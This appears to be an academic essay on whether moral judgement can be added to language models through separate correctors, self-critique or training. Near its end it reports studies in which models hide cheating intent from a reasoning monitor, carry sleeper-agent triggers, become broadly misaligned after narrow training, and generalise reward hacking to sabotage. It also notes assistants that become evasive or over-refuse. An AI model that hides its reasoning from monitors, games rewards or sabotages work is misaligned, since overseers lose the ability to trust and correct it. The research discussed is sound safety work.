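Graff argues that machines trained on examples may extend them wrongly, and that we could not tell in advance whether a given machine would do so. The argument builds on McDowell's use of the number series. People continue the series in the same way because they share a "form of life", which is partly biology and partly upbringing. Children naturally look where someone points and can imagine what would hurt another person. When adults correct them, they explain how an act was wrong, compare it to something familiar or ask, "How would you feel?" A network receives only a label, such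 as "wrong" or "wrong to this degree".

Graff imagines a healthcare robot looking after a forgetful patient who must not eat gluten. Developers use examples to train it to step in when he tries to buy food containing gluten. The robot may learn to react to anything that looks like bread, and then needlessly stop him from buying gluten-free bread when it appears in the shops.

Suppose that in 1,000 training examples, every food that looks like bread contains gluten and no other food does. The robot could then get a perfect score by learning either "looks like bread" or "contains gluten", and we couldn't tell from the score which one it had learned. If gluten-free bread makes up 30 of the patient's next 100 purchases, a robot that goes by appearance will wrongly stop him 30 times. It will also let him buy soy sauce, which is usually made with wheat.

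Graff sees some force in the reply that developers could use more examples, since this has worked well for recognizing images and writing text, but thinks moral cases are harder in two ways. A moral decision may depend on tone of voice or on memories that two people share, which developers can't easily put into a training example, whereas a photograph contains everything that an image classifier needs. Society also changes in ways that no training set covers in advance, as it did when people began flying drones over their neighbours' gardens.

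Graff allows that a trained machine could in principle act as well as a good person, or better, but it is hard to know that it will. When a person makes a moral mistake, we can explain what was wrong and judge from their reply whether they have understood, whereas we can only retrain a network, and it can't confirm that it has understood.

That last step is less convincing for language models than for the networks Graff mainly discusses. A developer can tell a language model in one sentence that gluten is what harms the patient, and can ask it why it stopped a purchase. Yu and colleagues' results also suggest that some of what people have in common reaches these models through text, even though they have no bodies or childhoods.

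However, a good explanation is weaker evidence from a model than from a person. When Choi and Kwon changed the facts of a dilemma, ten models mentioned the change every time they kept their old answer. They could describe the change without acting on it. Graff's way of assessing people relies on their stated reasons usually matching their conduct, and a builder would have to test whether this holds for a given model.

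Researchers can also test for the gluten mistake by offering the robot gluten-free bread and soy sauce. This works for any confusion that someone thinks of beforehand. Graff's worry still applies to confusions that nobody has thought of. The experiments by Liu and colleagues give it some support, since models that extend judgements to whatever looks similar will go wrong when cases that look alike differ morally.

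Graff suggests limiting moral machines to public decisions that leave officials little discretion, such as sharing out scarce treatment after a disaster, for which many countries already use checklists. Even for these decisions, Graff prefers rules, or rules combined with learning, to learning alone. Limiting machines to public decisions does not always prevent harm. Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because officials relied on checklists and algorithms when they should have looked at individual cases. Maria's message would fall outside Graff's limits because the right reply depends on her relationships with the people who ring.

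### Familiar cases and new ones

Everyone in this dispute can expect a trained corrector to do well on cases like those it learned from. If a builder trains one on an office's messages, holds back 1,000 for testing, and finds that it gets 95% of those right, neither McDowell nor Jackson, Pettit and Smith would have to change their minds. The same people wrote the training and test messages about the same sorts of events, so even a superficial similarity may be a reliable guide.

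They would expect different things when the corrector moves to a hospice. If right acts share a descriptive pattern, the corrector makes mistakes there because the office messages were too few or too similar, and more varied examples should reduce those mistakes. If moral concepts are shapeless in the strong sense, variety will help only where new cases happen to resemble old ones, unless the corrector has acquired the outlook that unites them. Those who regard moral wisdom as a skill with limits would expect experienced office workers to make mistakes in the hospice too, so the fair comparison is with those workers rather than a perfect score. On Graff's view, the corrector might do well or badly, and the builder could not predict which from its record in the office.

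A builder could test these expectations by moving the corrector through a series of workplaces and counting how many new examples it needs in each before it gets 95% right again. If it needs 1,000 in the hospice, 400 in a school and 100 in a newspaper office, something it learned in the earlier places is helping in the later ones, as a common pattern would. If it needs about 1,000 every time, it is learning each workplace from scratch.

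A falling count would still not show whether the pattern is non-moral, because staff in all these places describe events with moral words such as "betrayed" and "bullied". To find out, the builder would need descriptions from people who avoided such words and recorded what happened without knowing which details mattered.

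## Repairing the output: critique, revision and add-on correctors

A corrector that recognizes the reply to Maria's manager as wrong still has to find something better to send. A guard that can only pass or block replies would leave the manager without an answer, but a corrector that rewrites has several options. "Maria is away this month" keeps her confidence and tells the manager what the office needs to know. "I can't discuss where Maria is" also keeps her confidence, but may make the manager suspicious. "Maria is on holiday" keeps it too, but is a lie. A good repair removes the fault without adding a new one, and keeps as much of the draft's usefulness as it can.

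### The critique-and-revision loop

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, described an early and influential way to get such repairs from a language model. They worked at the AI company Anthropic and started with a model trained only to be helpful, which answered harmful requests as willingly as any others. Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers a request that is meant to draw out a harmful reply. When a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model recommends an app.
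2. An instruction tells the model to identify ways in which its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal. The model writes that using someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law.
3. Another instruction tells the model to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new answer advises the user not to do it.
4. The new answer replaces the old one, and the process returns to step 2.

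Each pair of critique and revision instructions expresses a principle, and the set of principles is the "constitution". Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles, many of them similar, and drew one at random for each round. They ran four rounds on each of 182,831 requests.

To measure the results, the researchers scored the answers with preference models, which are trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. With each round of revision, harmlessness scores rose and helpfulness scores fell, while a combined score rose. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm and that later improvements were harder to see. Using more principles made the revisions more varied but did not improve their harmlessness scores.

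Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the original responses. Writing a critique first helped small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. A model could therefore improve an answer without correctly explaining what was wrong with it.

The overstatement may come partly from the instructions, which are worded as if the answer is harmful. That is reasonable for requests designed to produce harmful answers. But the loop has no step for deciding that a draft is fine as it is, so if the same instructions were applied to the reply to Maria's worried colleague, the model would have to look for harm in a message that Maria wanted her assistant to send.

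Bai and colleagues also used the loop to produce training data, not as a permanent corrector. They trained a new model on the revised answers so that it would give answers of that kind at the first attempt. In a second stage, this model wrote pairs of answers, and another model chose the less harmful of each pair according to a principle. Those choices helped train a preference model, whose scores guided further training. Crowdworkers judged the final assistant less harmful than one trained on people's judgements of harm. With too much training, though, it became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful requests.

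### One general principle or many specific ones

A year later, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, asked whether a long list of principles was necessary. They kept the stage in which a model chooses the better of two answers, but changed the principles it used. One set had four principles for each of five potentially dangerous AI traits, such as a stated desire for power or survival. The other expressed a single idea, roughly "do what's best for humanity", in nine ways. In the most controlled comparison, the questions and answers were identical and only the principles differed.

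The preference models trained on the general idea spotted some of the traits nearly as well as the one trained on specific principles. They did worst on statements in which an AI insists on its own identity, preferring the safer answer nearly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less closely connected to the good of humanity. A builder concerned about this trait would do better to name it in a principle.

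On ordinary harmful content, the general idea did surprisingly well. The test used 500 pairs of answers for which four crowdworkers had agreed on the less harmful one. A preference model trained with the general idea and a broad range of questions picked the less harmful answer more often than one trained on people's judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness.

The general principle, "do what's best for humanity", worked for spotting the traits only in the largest models tested, which had 175 billion parameters, and not in those with 52 billion or fewer. This fits the version of the uncodifiability thesis according to which applying rules that give the right verdicts takes judgement. The principle is almost as short as "do the right thing", and a model can follow it only if it has already learned a good deal about what is best.

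Kundu and colleagues call this a potentially huge problem because it leaves the AI system to interpret the principle. They expect the interpretation to vary with culture, language and era, and to depend in some complicated way on the text the model learned from. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which considers the method from a legal perspective, adds that the resulting bias may be hard to detect before people start using the system.

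An assistant trained on the general principle without any examples of helpfulness also became evasive, telling users to consult human experts instead of answering them. Adding examples of helpfulness fixed this, and crowdworkers then rated the assistant nearly as harmless as one trained by the original method. But most of the new tests concerned what an AI says about itself, so they provide little evidence of how an assistant trained on the principle would handle Maria's three callers.

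Researchers have continued to use both approaches. *C3AI* (2025) reduced 58 of Anthropic's principles to 15 before training a model on them. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) included "Do what is best for humanity" among the robot constitutions it compared.

### A small model that edits other models' answers

*Aligner*, by Ji, Chen and colleagues, is the closest of these systems to a portable corrector because it remains a separate component. Ji and colleagues collected about 27,000 questions and had eight language models answer them. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators then revised the answers to meet principles of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, leaving unchanged any that already did.

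Training began with a warm-up in which the small model learned to copy answers. Only then did it learn to change them, by adjusting its weights to make the corrected answer *y′* as probable as possible given the question *x* and the original answer *y*. In the notation used earlier, it minimized the average of

−log μ(*y′* | *y*, *x*).

The warm-up improved the final results, which makes sense for an editor that should leave most of a good draft alone. The trained corrector also varied how much it changed the draft. The researchers found a direction in its internal activity that corresponded to correcting rather than copying. Pushing the activity one way along it made the corrector copy the draft, and pushing it the other way made it rewrite more.

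The middle-sized version, with 7 billion parameters, improved helpfulness by an average of 21.9% and harmlessness by 23.8% across 11 models. These percentages are net win rates:

(wins − losses) / (wins + losses + draws) × 100%.

If judges compared 1,000 corrected answers with the originals, preferred 500 of the corrected ones and 262 of the originals, and called the rest equal, the gain would be 23.8%. A tiny improvement counts as much as a large one, so this doesn't mean that the answers contained 23.8% less harm. A corrector that ruins some answers can still get a high score by slightly improving many others.

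GPT-4 first judged each pair and gave reasons, and human annotators then checked its judgements. Quality inspectors agreed with the crowdworkers on 82% of the cases they sampled. But the annotators could see GPT-4's judgements, and GPT-4 had written some of the corrections used in training, so it may have been biased towards answers in its own style.

The test questions also resembled the training questions. Ji and colleagues calculated both averages from 700 questions from each of two collections of harmful or sensitive questions. One of these, BeaverTails, comes from the same research project as some of the training data. The paper's abstract gives a much higher average for helpfulness, 68.9%, which matches the average for two other tests, one on empathetic conversation and one on reasoning about dialogues. The training and test examples for the empathy test came from the same collection.

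Six of the 11 models had supplied answers for the training data, and GPT-4 and Llama2-70B-Chat had supplied corrections. The other three, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Beaver-7B, gained an average of about 29% in helpfulness and 18% in harmlessness. Claude 2 accounts for most of both gains, but all three improved, so the corrector did work on models that had not contributed to its training data. All 11 models are now long out of date, and newer ones may need less correction.

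A separate editor did not always beat a model that corrected itself. The researchers also gave four models instructions like those in *Constitutional AI*, without training them, and tried another method of self-critique. The table shows the net gains in harmlessness.

| Producer | Constitutional AI instructions | Self-critique | Separate corrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 15.3% | 26.9% |
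| Alpaca2-7B | 24.1% | 14.4% | 58.9% |
| Beaver-7B | 7.7% | −11.6% | 9.0% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 27.4% | 11.1% | 19.5% |

The separate corrector was best for three of the four models, but Llama2-13B-Chat did better with the instructions. GPT-4 gained more helpfulness from self-critique (26.6%) than from the corrector (17.5%). A capable model may have information about the subject that a small corrector lacks, which helps when the revision must be useful as well as harmless.

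### Asking a model to correct itself

If a model can repair its own answers, a builder may not need a separate corrector. Ganguli and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* that models trained with human feedback can do this. Kundu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on both papers, report that the 2023 study found the ability emerged at 22 billion parameters. The instructions in this research are very general. A typical one asks the model to ensure that its answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes, without specifying what might be wrong with it.

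A builder could repeat such an instruction until the answer stops changing. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, tested this on six tasks, mostly with one 7-billion-parameter model. Performance settled after the first round on most multiple-choice questions, and within about six rounds on average on open-ended writing tasks, such as making a text less toxic. The model's confidence in its answers also rose over successive rounds.

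To see what was changing inside the model, Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on toxic and non-toxic comments and measured how closely the model's activity matched the pattern the classifier had learned. The match also settled while the instructions stayed the same. But when they inserted immoral instructions in rounds 2, 5 and 8, the activity shifted towards toxicity at once, even after several rounds of moral instructions, so the earlier corrections had given the model no lasting resistance. They regard their results as support for the view that this kind of self-correction is superficial.

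An answer can also stop changing without being right. Let *f* be one round of correction, so that

*y*₁ = *f*(*x*, *y*₀), *y*₂ = *f*(*x*, *y*₁), and so on.

Apart from chance, the result depends only on the request *x* and the first draft *y*₀, however many rounds the builder runs. Extra rounds can't lower the error floor because they add no information about who is asking for Maria.

*Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), another study from the same group, tested whether models that correct an answer can identify what was wrong with it. It used questions that invite stereotypes. In one, Mark and Margaret are walking in a park when they see a small child crying alone, and the model has to say which of them lacks empathy. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. The researchers told models with 1 to 8 billion parameters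 to avoid stereotypes, and separately asked them whether a text with a biased answer stereotyped a particular group, such as men.

In the cases that a model corrected successfully, it also identified the stereotyped group correctly 66.6% of the time for gender, 64.9% for age and 63.2% for nationality. The question about the group had a yes-or-no answer, so a model could often have got it right by guessing.

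The researchers then trained models on short texts with different parts removed, to find out which parts helped. Describing the situation helped, and so did stating what to do, such as treating men and women equally. Pointing out that a stereotype was present usually didn't help, and in 9 of 10 tests the best results came from texts without that statement. When they replaced it with a longer explanation of where the stereotype came from, the smallest model's accuracy on gender questions was 70.2%, down from 83.8% before any of this training. Training that improved correction also made diagnosis worse in 5 of 10 tests.

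These models may have learned to choose "not answerable" whenever a question about two people looked like a trap. That shortcut gives the right answer in the park example, so the correction would look reliable there. But if the text added that Mark laughed at the child and walked away, the right answer would be Mark, and a model relying on the shortcut would still choose "not answerable".

### Finding the fault before fixing it

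Better training can connect the repair to the diagnosis. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*, observe that some offensive remarks contain an obvious slur while others only imply something. "Let's donate a boat for them to go home", said of immigrants, contains no offensive word. For remarks with obvious signs, they trained models to find the offending words and remove them. For the others, they trained models to work through a longer series of questions:

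1. What actions does the reply mention or imply?
2. What would the consequences be?
3. Which moral concerns, such as care or fairness, do those consequences involve?
4. Does the reply agree or conflict with those concerns?
5. Which actions have to change for the reply to become acceptable?

The researchers trained three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on conversations about everyday morality and on toxic text. They tested the models on other material, including 420 harmful replies that chatbots had given after users bypassed their safety training. When the models were simply told to revise these replies, 50.5% to 60.2% of the revisions were free of harmful content. Training on both kinds of diagnosis raised this to 90.0% to 94.4%. The test measured only whether a revised reply was still harmful, so a model that turned every reply into a refusal would have scored 100%.

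Chen and colleagues also checked whether the corrections used the diagnoses. When they swapped random actions or words for the ones a model had identified as wrong, the corrected replies became more similar to the original immoral content, as expected if the model had been using its diagnosis to decide what to remove.

The researchers also gave the diagnoses to three models that had not had the special training, and asked those models to correct biased answers. With diagnoses from the five-question method, the models gave the unbiased answer in 88.7% to 93.7% of cases. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning from a model trained on the same data, they did so in about 60% of cases on gender and nationality and 82% on disability. A builder could therefore attach the diagnosis to different models and let each rewrite its own answers. But in these questions too, the unbiased answer was that nobody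 could tell.

### When corrections change the producer

Ji and colleagues' corrector can work without changing the model that produced the answer, but builders often use corrections as training data, as Bai and colleagues did. The effect depends on the training method. When Ji and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B directly on corrected answers, its harmlessness improved by 63.7% and its helpfulness by 14.0%. When they used the same kind of data for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its answers, harmlessness improved by 62.6% but helpfulness fell by 38.9%. They attribute the fall to cautious answers that contained less information.

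Kolář's "conscience step" also works through training. The experiment used a known problem called emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad habit, in this case cheating on programming tasks, starts to behave badly elsewhere too. While the model was learning to cheat, it also reviewed its own answers by asking whether its motive, reasoning and result were ethical. If an answer failed, the system produced an ethical alternative, and the model learned to prefer it. Kolář gave this ethical part of the training a tenth of the weight of the main task:

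total loss = task loss + 0.1 × ethics loss.

The model learned to cheat at programming just as well as before, but on 24 unrelated questions it scored 91 out of 100 for ethical behaviour, compared with 85 with no treatment and 87 with a version of Constitutional AI. A larger model did the scoring, and it sometimes gave only 85 or 90 to harmless answers it disagreed with, so a difference of a few points may not mean much. The wording of the question hardly mattered. "What would Jesus do?" worked about as well as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which suggests that the model relied more on what it had already learned about ethics than on the principle it was given.

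Kolář also tried the method on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a trigger sets off bad behaviour. The review found no problem before the trigger appeared, because the answers were still normal. Once the bad behaviour had started, the review detected it and training corrected it.

Training that penalizes the signs of bad behaviour can teach a model to hide them. Baker and colleagues (2025), an OpenAI-led team, showed this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and had a second model check its written reasoning for signs of cheating. When they also penalized flagged reasoning, the first model learned to hide its intention and kept cheating. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty had worked. Baker and colleagues recommend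 against strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning.

This penalty was applied during training, not after the fact. A model can reduce the penalty by cheating less or by writing less about its cheating, and training reinforces whichever works. A corrector that edits finished text and sends no feedback to the producer doesn't create this pressure, but its edits can also make the text misrepresent what the producer did. If an engineer's report says "we skipped the second safety test" and a corrector deletes the sentence, the reader no longer learns that the engineers skipped the test.

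The pressure returns as soon as the producer, whether a person or a machine, learns from the corrections. If a corrector keeps blocking replies that contain the word "hospital", Maria's assistant may start writing that she is "recovering from her operation". Fewer messages would be blocked, but the manager would find out even more than before.

### Across producers, but not yet across situations

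These experiments give good evidence that the same repair method can work on output from different models. One small corrector improved answers from 11 models, including three that had no part in making its training data, and diagnoses from one model helped three others.

The evidence that correctors work across subjects is weaker. Chen and colleagues' models learned from everyday moral conversations and toxic text, and did well on harmful chatbot replies. Liu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on five kinds of stereotype, and it also improved on three others: religion, physical appearance and sexual orientation. A 1-billion-parameter model didn't, and got worse on two of them. But almost all the safety tests use toxic, biased or dangerous text, so a corrector that removes slurs and bomb-making instructions may not help with a loan refusal or a joke at a funeral.

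None of these experiments tested portability across situations by keeping the request and the draft the same and changing only the circumstances. Ji and colleagues' corrector could not have passed such a test, because it receives only the request *x* and the draft *y*. A corrector that also received the circumstances *c* might pass, since Choi and Kwon's guard judged actions well when it was given the situation. However, judging an action is easier than rewriting a message.

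A builder could run the test by placing each of 100 drafts in two situations, one where it is right as it stands and one where it needs repair. A corrector that rewrote every draft would be wrong in at least half of the 200 cases. The usual scoring method would not reveal this, because a judge just compares the original with the rewrite and picks the less harmful text. If a corrector removed any mention of Maria's illness from every reply, the judge would probably prefer the more discreet version each time, without knowing that one of the callers was a doctor.

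## Whether judgement can be separated from what it judges

A builder who tests a corrector decides which facts it receives. In an office, those facts usually come from whoever took the call. Suppose a doctor calls to ask where Maria is and explains that she is treating Maria's flatmate, but the assistant is busy and writes down only "Caller asked where Maria is." A corrector that reads only this note and the draft reply cannot tell that the caller is a doctor or that she is treating Maria's flatmate.

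Let *n*(*s*) be the producer's record of the situation *s*. A corrector that relies on this record computes

*y′* = *f*(*x*, *y*, *n*(*s*)),

so it has to treat two situations alike whenever they lead to the same request, draft and record. It counts as a context-reading corrector, but if the producer missed a fact or left it out, the corrector cannot see it either. How much this matters depends on how much of moral skill lies in noticing.

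### Noticing before judging

Vance and Werner (2022), in *Attentional Moral Perception*, use an example from the philosopher Laurence Blum to explain why McDowell and others compare virtue to a perceptual skill. John and Joan are sitting on a subway train while a woman stands nearby with two full shopping bags. John is aware of her but pays her little attention, while Joan notices that she is uncomfortable. John may agree with Joan about when people should give up their seats, but he doesn't see that this is such an occasion. A correction applied after the fact could not help him, because he produces no output to correct.

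Vance and Werner think a good person need not see wrongness the way people see colours. She need only attend to ordinary facts that make a moral difference, such as someone's wince, or a red traffic light when a car has hit a pedestrian. Software can record facts like these, which is encouraging for a builder. But the colour of a light is irrelevant to most moral questions, so someone still has to pick out what matters from everything the software records.

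The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) points out that almost every moral theory needs this step. A possible exception is a utilitarianism that calculates the consequences of every choice afresh, since its task is the same each time. But utilitarians who recommend everyday rules need people to recognize the unusual situations in which those rules give the wrong answer.

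According to Tsu, generalists think that rules play an essential part in moral perception, and particularists deny it. Medieval Catholic casuists, who reasoned about morality case by case, tried to capture every feature of an act with a fixed set of questions: who does it, to whom, where, when, why, how and by what means. A builder could make the assistant answer these before the corrector runs. In answering "to whom?", the assistant would state that the caller is a doctor. But it could answer "why?" only with what the manager chose to reveal, and none of the questions covers the third person asleep in the flat.

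Moral skill also requires weighing what one notices. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a medical researcher who sees that someone is ill and that caring for this patient would take resources from research that could help many others later. The researcher still has to weigh these facts to decide what to do, and a second person could usefully check how the researcher weighed them, even without noticing anything new.

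### Reasons that fall silent

McDowell claims that courageous people do not weigh danger as a reason to run away. His claim rests on Aristotle's distinction between virtue and continence, where continence means doing the right thing after overcoming a wish to do otherwise. If brave people weighed danger against a stronger reason to stay, we would expect them to feel some inclination to run, and they would be hard to tell apart from people who are merely continent. McDowell therefore says that the requirement to stand firm silences the danger instead of outweighing it, though brave people still care about staying alive.

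Weighing two considerations against each other can give a different verdict from letting one rule out the other. Suppose eight people in Maria's office would enjoy hearing why she is away. A corrector counts each person's curiosity as +0.5 and breaking Maria's confidence as −3. The score for telling all eight is 4 − 3 = +1, so the corrector approves the message. If Maria's confidence means that their curiosity doesn't count as a reason to tell them, the score is −3 however many of them are curious.

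Baxley objects in *The price of virtue* that acting virtuously can mean giving up something of value, and that a wise person recognizes the loss. This seems right about the doctor's call, where the danger to the flatmate outweighs Maria's request for silence but does not cancel it. McDowell's defenders can reply that silencing happens less often than he suggests, and that it applies to idle curiosity but not to a friend's request. A builder would then have to find out which considerations drop out altogether and which are only outweighed.

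A producer with a corrector attached resembles the continent person, because one part drafts something wrong and another part stops it. The final message may be exactly what a virtuous person would have sent. But if the corrector fails, the wrong draft goes out, since nothing in the producer favours a better one.

### Experiments on noticing

Most tests of moral judgement in language models don't check whether a model notices what matters morally. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated models' ethical competence. All but one asked for verdicts, and 52 compared the models' answers with a reference standard, such as crowdworkers' judgements. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. By the researchers' assessment, just one gave models a raw stream of information instead of a case that someone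 had already edited. They describe this editing as "doing 99% of the work on behalf of the model".

Most test cases, like the sentences given to Delphi, come with the relevant facts already selected and described in moral words, and they often end with a question that makes it clear there is a dilemma. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this editing helps, in two experiments with six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

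In each experiment, the models and members of the public answered questions about 12 short cases. They listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why each one mattered, reached a conclusion and said what further information they would want. Nearly 600 other people then compared pairs of answers on each of these five points. The cases in the first experiment came from published research. For the second, the researchers took unpublished stories, removed morally loaded language and placed the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. They also collected answers from professional philosophers.

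The researchers gave each model a score, β, relative to the public's answers. A model with score β has a

1 / (1 + *e*^(−β))

chance of winning a comparison with them. On the published cases, four of the six models were significantly better than the public at identifying relevant features, and none was worse. GPT-4o did best, with a score of 0.33, which corresponds to winning about 58% of comparisons. On the new cases, no model was significantly better and three were significantly worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 0.14 to −0.35, or from winning about 53% of comparisons to about 41%.

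Two models were also worse than the public at weighting the features of the new cases. No model differed significantly from the public in giving reasons or reaching conclusions, which suggests that a model can reason acceptably about the facts it picks out even when they are the wrong ones. The philosophers did no better than the public on any of the five points.

The comparison favoured the humans, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each case but used each model's first. They did this in both experiments, however, so it doesn't explain the reversal. The published cases may have been in the models' training data, which might explain part of it. Twelve cases about personal relationships are also a small sample, and much stronger models have since replaced all six.

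Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion about eight newer models in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They generated 1,000 cases and added material that should make no difference, such as an emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated conversation. Each model listed the morally relevant features with and without the additions, and software measured how similar the two lists were in meaning. The models' average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, whereas lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. The additions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the features were about. A much smaller model's two lists were sometimes no more similar than lists for unrelated cases, so the measure can detect failures.

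A model that gave the same generic list every time would also pass this test, as Kilov and colleagues acknowledge. So would one that missed the same fact with and without the additions. The average can also stay high despite a serious omission. Suppose nine of the ten features in a list each have a counterpart in the other list with a similarity of 0.87, but the closest match for the tenth, that the caller is a doctor, is only 0.60. The average is still 0.843, as good as many of the newer models' scores. The test therefore shows that these models are hard to distract, but not that they notice as much as people do.

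The researchers avoided using another language model as a judge. A judge can tell whether an answer identifies the right facts only if it can identify them itself, which is the ability being tested. They compare using a model as a judge to having students mark each other's homework. The same problem affects any corrector meant to catch what a producer failed to notice.

### Whether the right reasons matter

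McDowell holds that an act doesn't show kindness if the person needed a further incentive to do it, such as a good reputation. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser similarly argued in 2015 that an autonomous weapon could not make decisions for the right reasons, even if its decisions matched or improved on a good soldier's. They imagine a racist who joins an army fighting a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity. He obeys the rules of war, but his reasons still make his conduct morally troubling. A machine wouldn't share his hatred, but on their view it would also lack a good soldier's reasons.

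The assistant's motive makes little difference to many outputs. A doctor learns what she needs to know whether the assistant answers out of concern or out of fear of a complaint. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) separates moral competence in a strong sense, which requires motivation and concern for others, from the study of what models produce in moral situations. A corrector without such competence could still improve what people receive.

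The reasons behind an output matter more when the output expresses them. If a corrector turns a company's curt letter to a widow into a warm one, the letter expresses sympathy that nobody at the company felt. She may still prefer it, but she could reasonably feel deceived if she found out. If an employer dismisses someone because of their race, no rewording of the dismissal letter can make the dismissal fair.

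A producer's reasons also affect what it does next. The racist soldier obeys the rules as long as they allow him to kill the people he hates, so his good record is weak evidence of how he would treat them if they were his prisoners. A builder who looks only at corrected outputs won't learn how a producer's reasons would lead it to act in other situations.

### Advice from something that has not lived

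In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to argue that moral problems are personal in a way that technical ones are not. In his main example, Adam must decide whether doctors should keep treating his father, Zack, who is in a coma. With more treatment, Zack would probably live another ten years in reduced health. Without it, he would probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests, and sleeps easily that night.

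Sparrow considers Adam foolish, though he sees nothing wrong with using an app to calculate mortgage payments or following an engineer's advice about a car. Anyone could calculate the payments for the borrower, but the decision about Zack is Adam's, and so is any remorse that follows. Sparrow also argues that the force of moral advice depends partly on the life of the person who gives it. An app has never faced a choice like Adam's, but someone who has faced the same choice about a parent can help him see what is at stake.

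However, Sparrow accepts that facts and theoretical advice can come from anyone. If a corrector points out that the caller is treating Maria's flatmate, the assistant can use that fact whatever its source. Sparrow's argument is a stronger objection to a corrector that tells people what to do and spares them from thinking about it. Even then, the main problem may not be that the corrector is a machine, because Adam would have been just as shallow if he had followed a panel of human ethicists in the same way.

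If a corrector that works only on outputs blocks the reply to the doctor and the flatmate dies, nobody can blame the corrector as they could blame a colleague. The people who installed it and those who relied on it have to answer for the decision.

### A limit on filters outside a model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical argument against relying on a separate check. They study filters that screen requests before a language model receives them, and filters that screen its answers. They conclude that no external filter that runs in a practical amount of time can be guaranteed to work for every model, because for some possible models it cannot distinguish harmful material from harmless material. For answers, this holds even if the filter can run for longer than the model did. They find a similar limit for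 filters that rewrite requests instead of rejecting them.

The proofs rest on cryptographic assumptions that certain problems can't be solved quickly. They also use specially designed models, which the researchers concede behave in a contrived way. The theorem therefore doesn't show how often a filter would fail on an ordinary model. It also doesn't apply where harm is easy to recognize. Ball and colleagues accept that filtering answers is trivial in such cases, so a bank can still keep card numbers out of outgoing email.

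They defend the use of contrived examples by pointing out that in computer security, weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real attacks. In 2016, a thief used one such weakness to take more than $60 million from a system built on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. This is a fair warning to anyone who would rely on a filter when the model might be working against it, but Maria's assistant isn't trying to get anything past the corrector.

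Ball and colleagues argue that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement. The theorem only partly supports this. It shows that an external filter offers no general guarantee, but not that building judgement into a model offers one.

A filter that checks a model's output may miss things if it is much weaker than the model. But if the filter is as capable as the model and more trustworthy, a builder could use it to do the work instead. One answer is that two equally capable systems may make different mistakes, so one can catch some of the other's.

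### Ethics trained into the producer

A builder who doubts that ethics can be added afterwards may try to train it into the system that produces the output. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. Anthropic published the document in January 2026 and uses it in training its Claude models. It describes the values and behaviour the company wants them to have. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions but generally prefers good judgement to strict rules. Askell and colleagues want Claude to understand a situation well enough to construct the rules itself.

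One of their reasons is their belief that teaching Claude even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its understanding of what it is. Their example is a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional topic, even in unusual cases where this isn't in the person's interest. Claude might learn from this rule that it is the kind of entity that cares more about "covering myself" than about the person it is talking to. It might then behave defensively on other subjects too.

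They describe this as their current understanding and report no experiment on the rule about professional help. But experiments on emergent misalignment, the effect that Kolář's "conscience step" was meant to reduce, support the general claim that narrow training can have broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans, although the training data did not cover such subjects. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with almost none of the original model's.

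In a second version of the training, the answers contained the same kind of insecure code, but the user asked for it for a computer security class. This did not produce the broad misalignment. Providing the code looked like a betrayal of the user in the first version, but like help with a lesson in the second. So the reason behind an output can affect what a model learns from producing it, even though that reason may not matter to the person who receives the output.

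Later in 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect in more realistic training. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious users. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but some of the misconduct remained when it worked as an agent. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared.

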